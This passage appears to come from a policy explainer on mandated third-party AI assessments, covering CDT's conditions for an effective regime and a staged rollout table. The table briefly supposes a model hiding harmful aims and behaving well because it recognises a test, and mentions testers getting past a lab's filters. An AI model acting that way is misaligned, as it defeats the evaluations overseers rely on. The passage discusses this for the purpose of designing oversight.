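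CDT is more worried about how a mandate could go wrong. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. An effective one would therefore have to meet at least these conditions:

- **It examines the right risks.** Most industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk, Broadband Breakfast notes, and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.
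- **It reflects how people will use a system.** This is hard to predict, and CDT finds little agreement on what the main risks are or how they might arise.
- **Companies can't take it over.** CDT is concerned about industry capture, and about "regulatory moats", rules that keep smaller competitors out.
- **Someone can act on the findings.** Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, argues that testing alone won't change what companies do.

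Only the second condition depends heavily on better science. Lawmakers could meet the others now by deciding what to cover, who runs the system and what happens after a bad result. A frontier mandate would still leave most civil rights harms to other laws, and its text should state this so that nobody mistakes a favourable report on biological weapons for proof that a model is fair.

### What could start now?

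The Carnegie approach and CDT's conditions both fit a mandate introduced in stages. Illinois has delayed its audits until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act ties its strictest duty to the licensing of the first reviewer. Legislators could instead schedule each duty according to how ready the methods and reviewers are.

| Part of a mandate | When it could start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and security audits | Now | Existing firms know how to check records, permissions and networks |
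| Minimum time and access for outside testers | Now | Labs can grant both without any new science |
| Safety duties for reviewers | Before any compulsory test of dangerous abilities | The 2026 breaches showed what a careless test can do |
| Adequacy assessments of the largest labs | After a year or so of preparation | Officials need to write criteria and license reviewers |
| Outside tests of every major release by every lab | As the number of reviewers grows | A sudden demand for about 200 specialists could fill the field with weak ones |
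| Automatic limits based on a capability score | When different scoring methods agree | A scoring rule can reverse the result |
| Certificates that a model has no hidden harmful aims | When reviewers can detect a model that hides them | A model may behave well because it recognizes the test |

Adequacy assessments can start before the last two because a reviewer often doesn't need an exact score. If testers get past Larkfield's filters one time in five, an assessor can call the filters inadequate without knowing the model's time horizon.

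Some tests will remain inconclusive, so the law should specify in advance who bears the uncertainty. It could require a lab to use the stronger safeguards until the evidence shows they are unnecessary. If one method gave Larkfield's model a horizon of 11 hours and another gave it 71, Larkfield would have to prepare for 71. Some harmless models would have unnecessary safeguards, but Larkfield would have a good reason to help pay for longer and more reliable tests.
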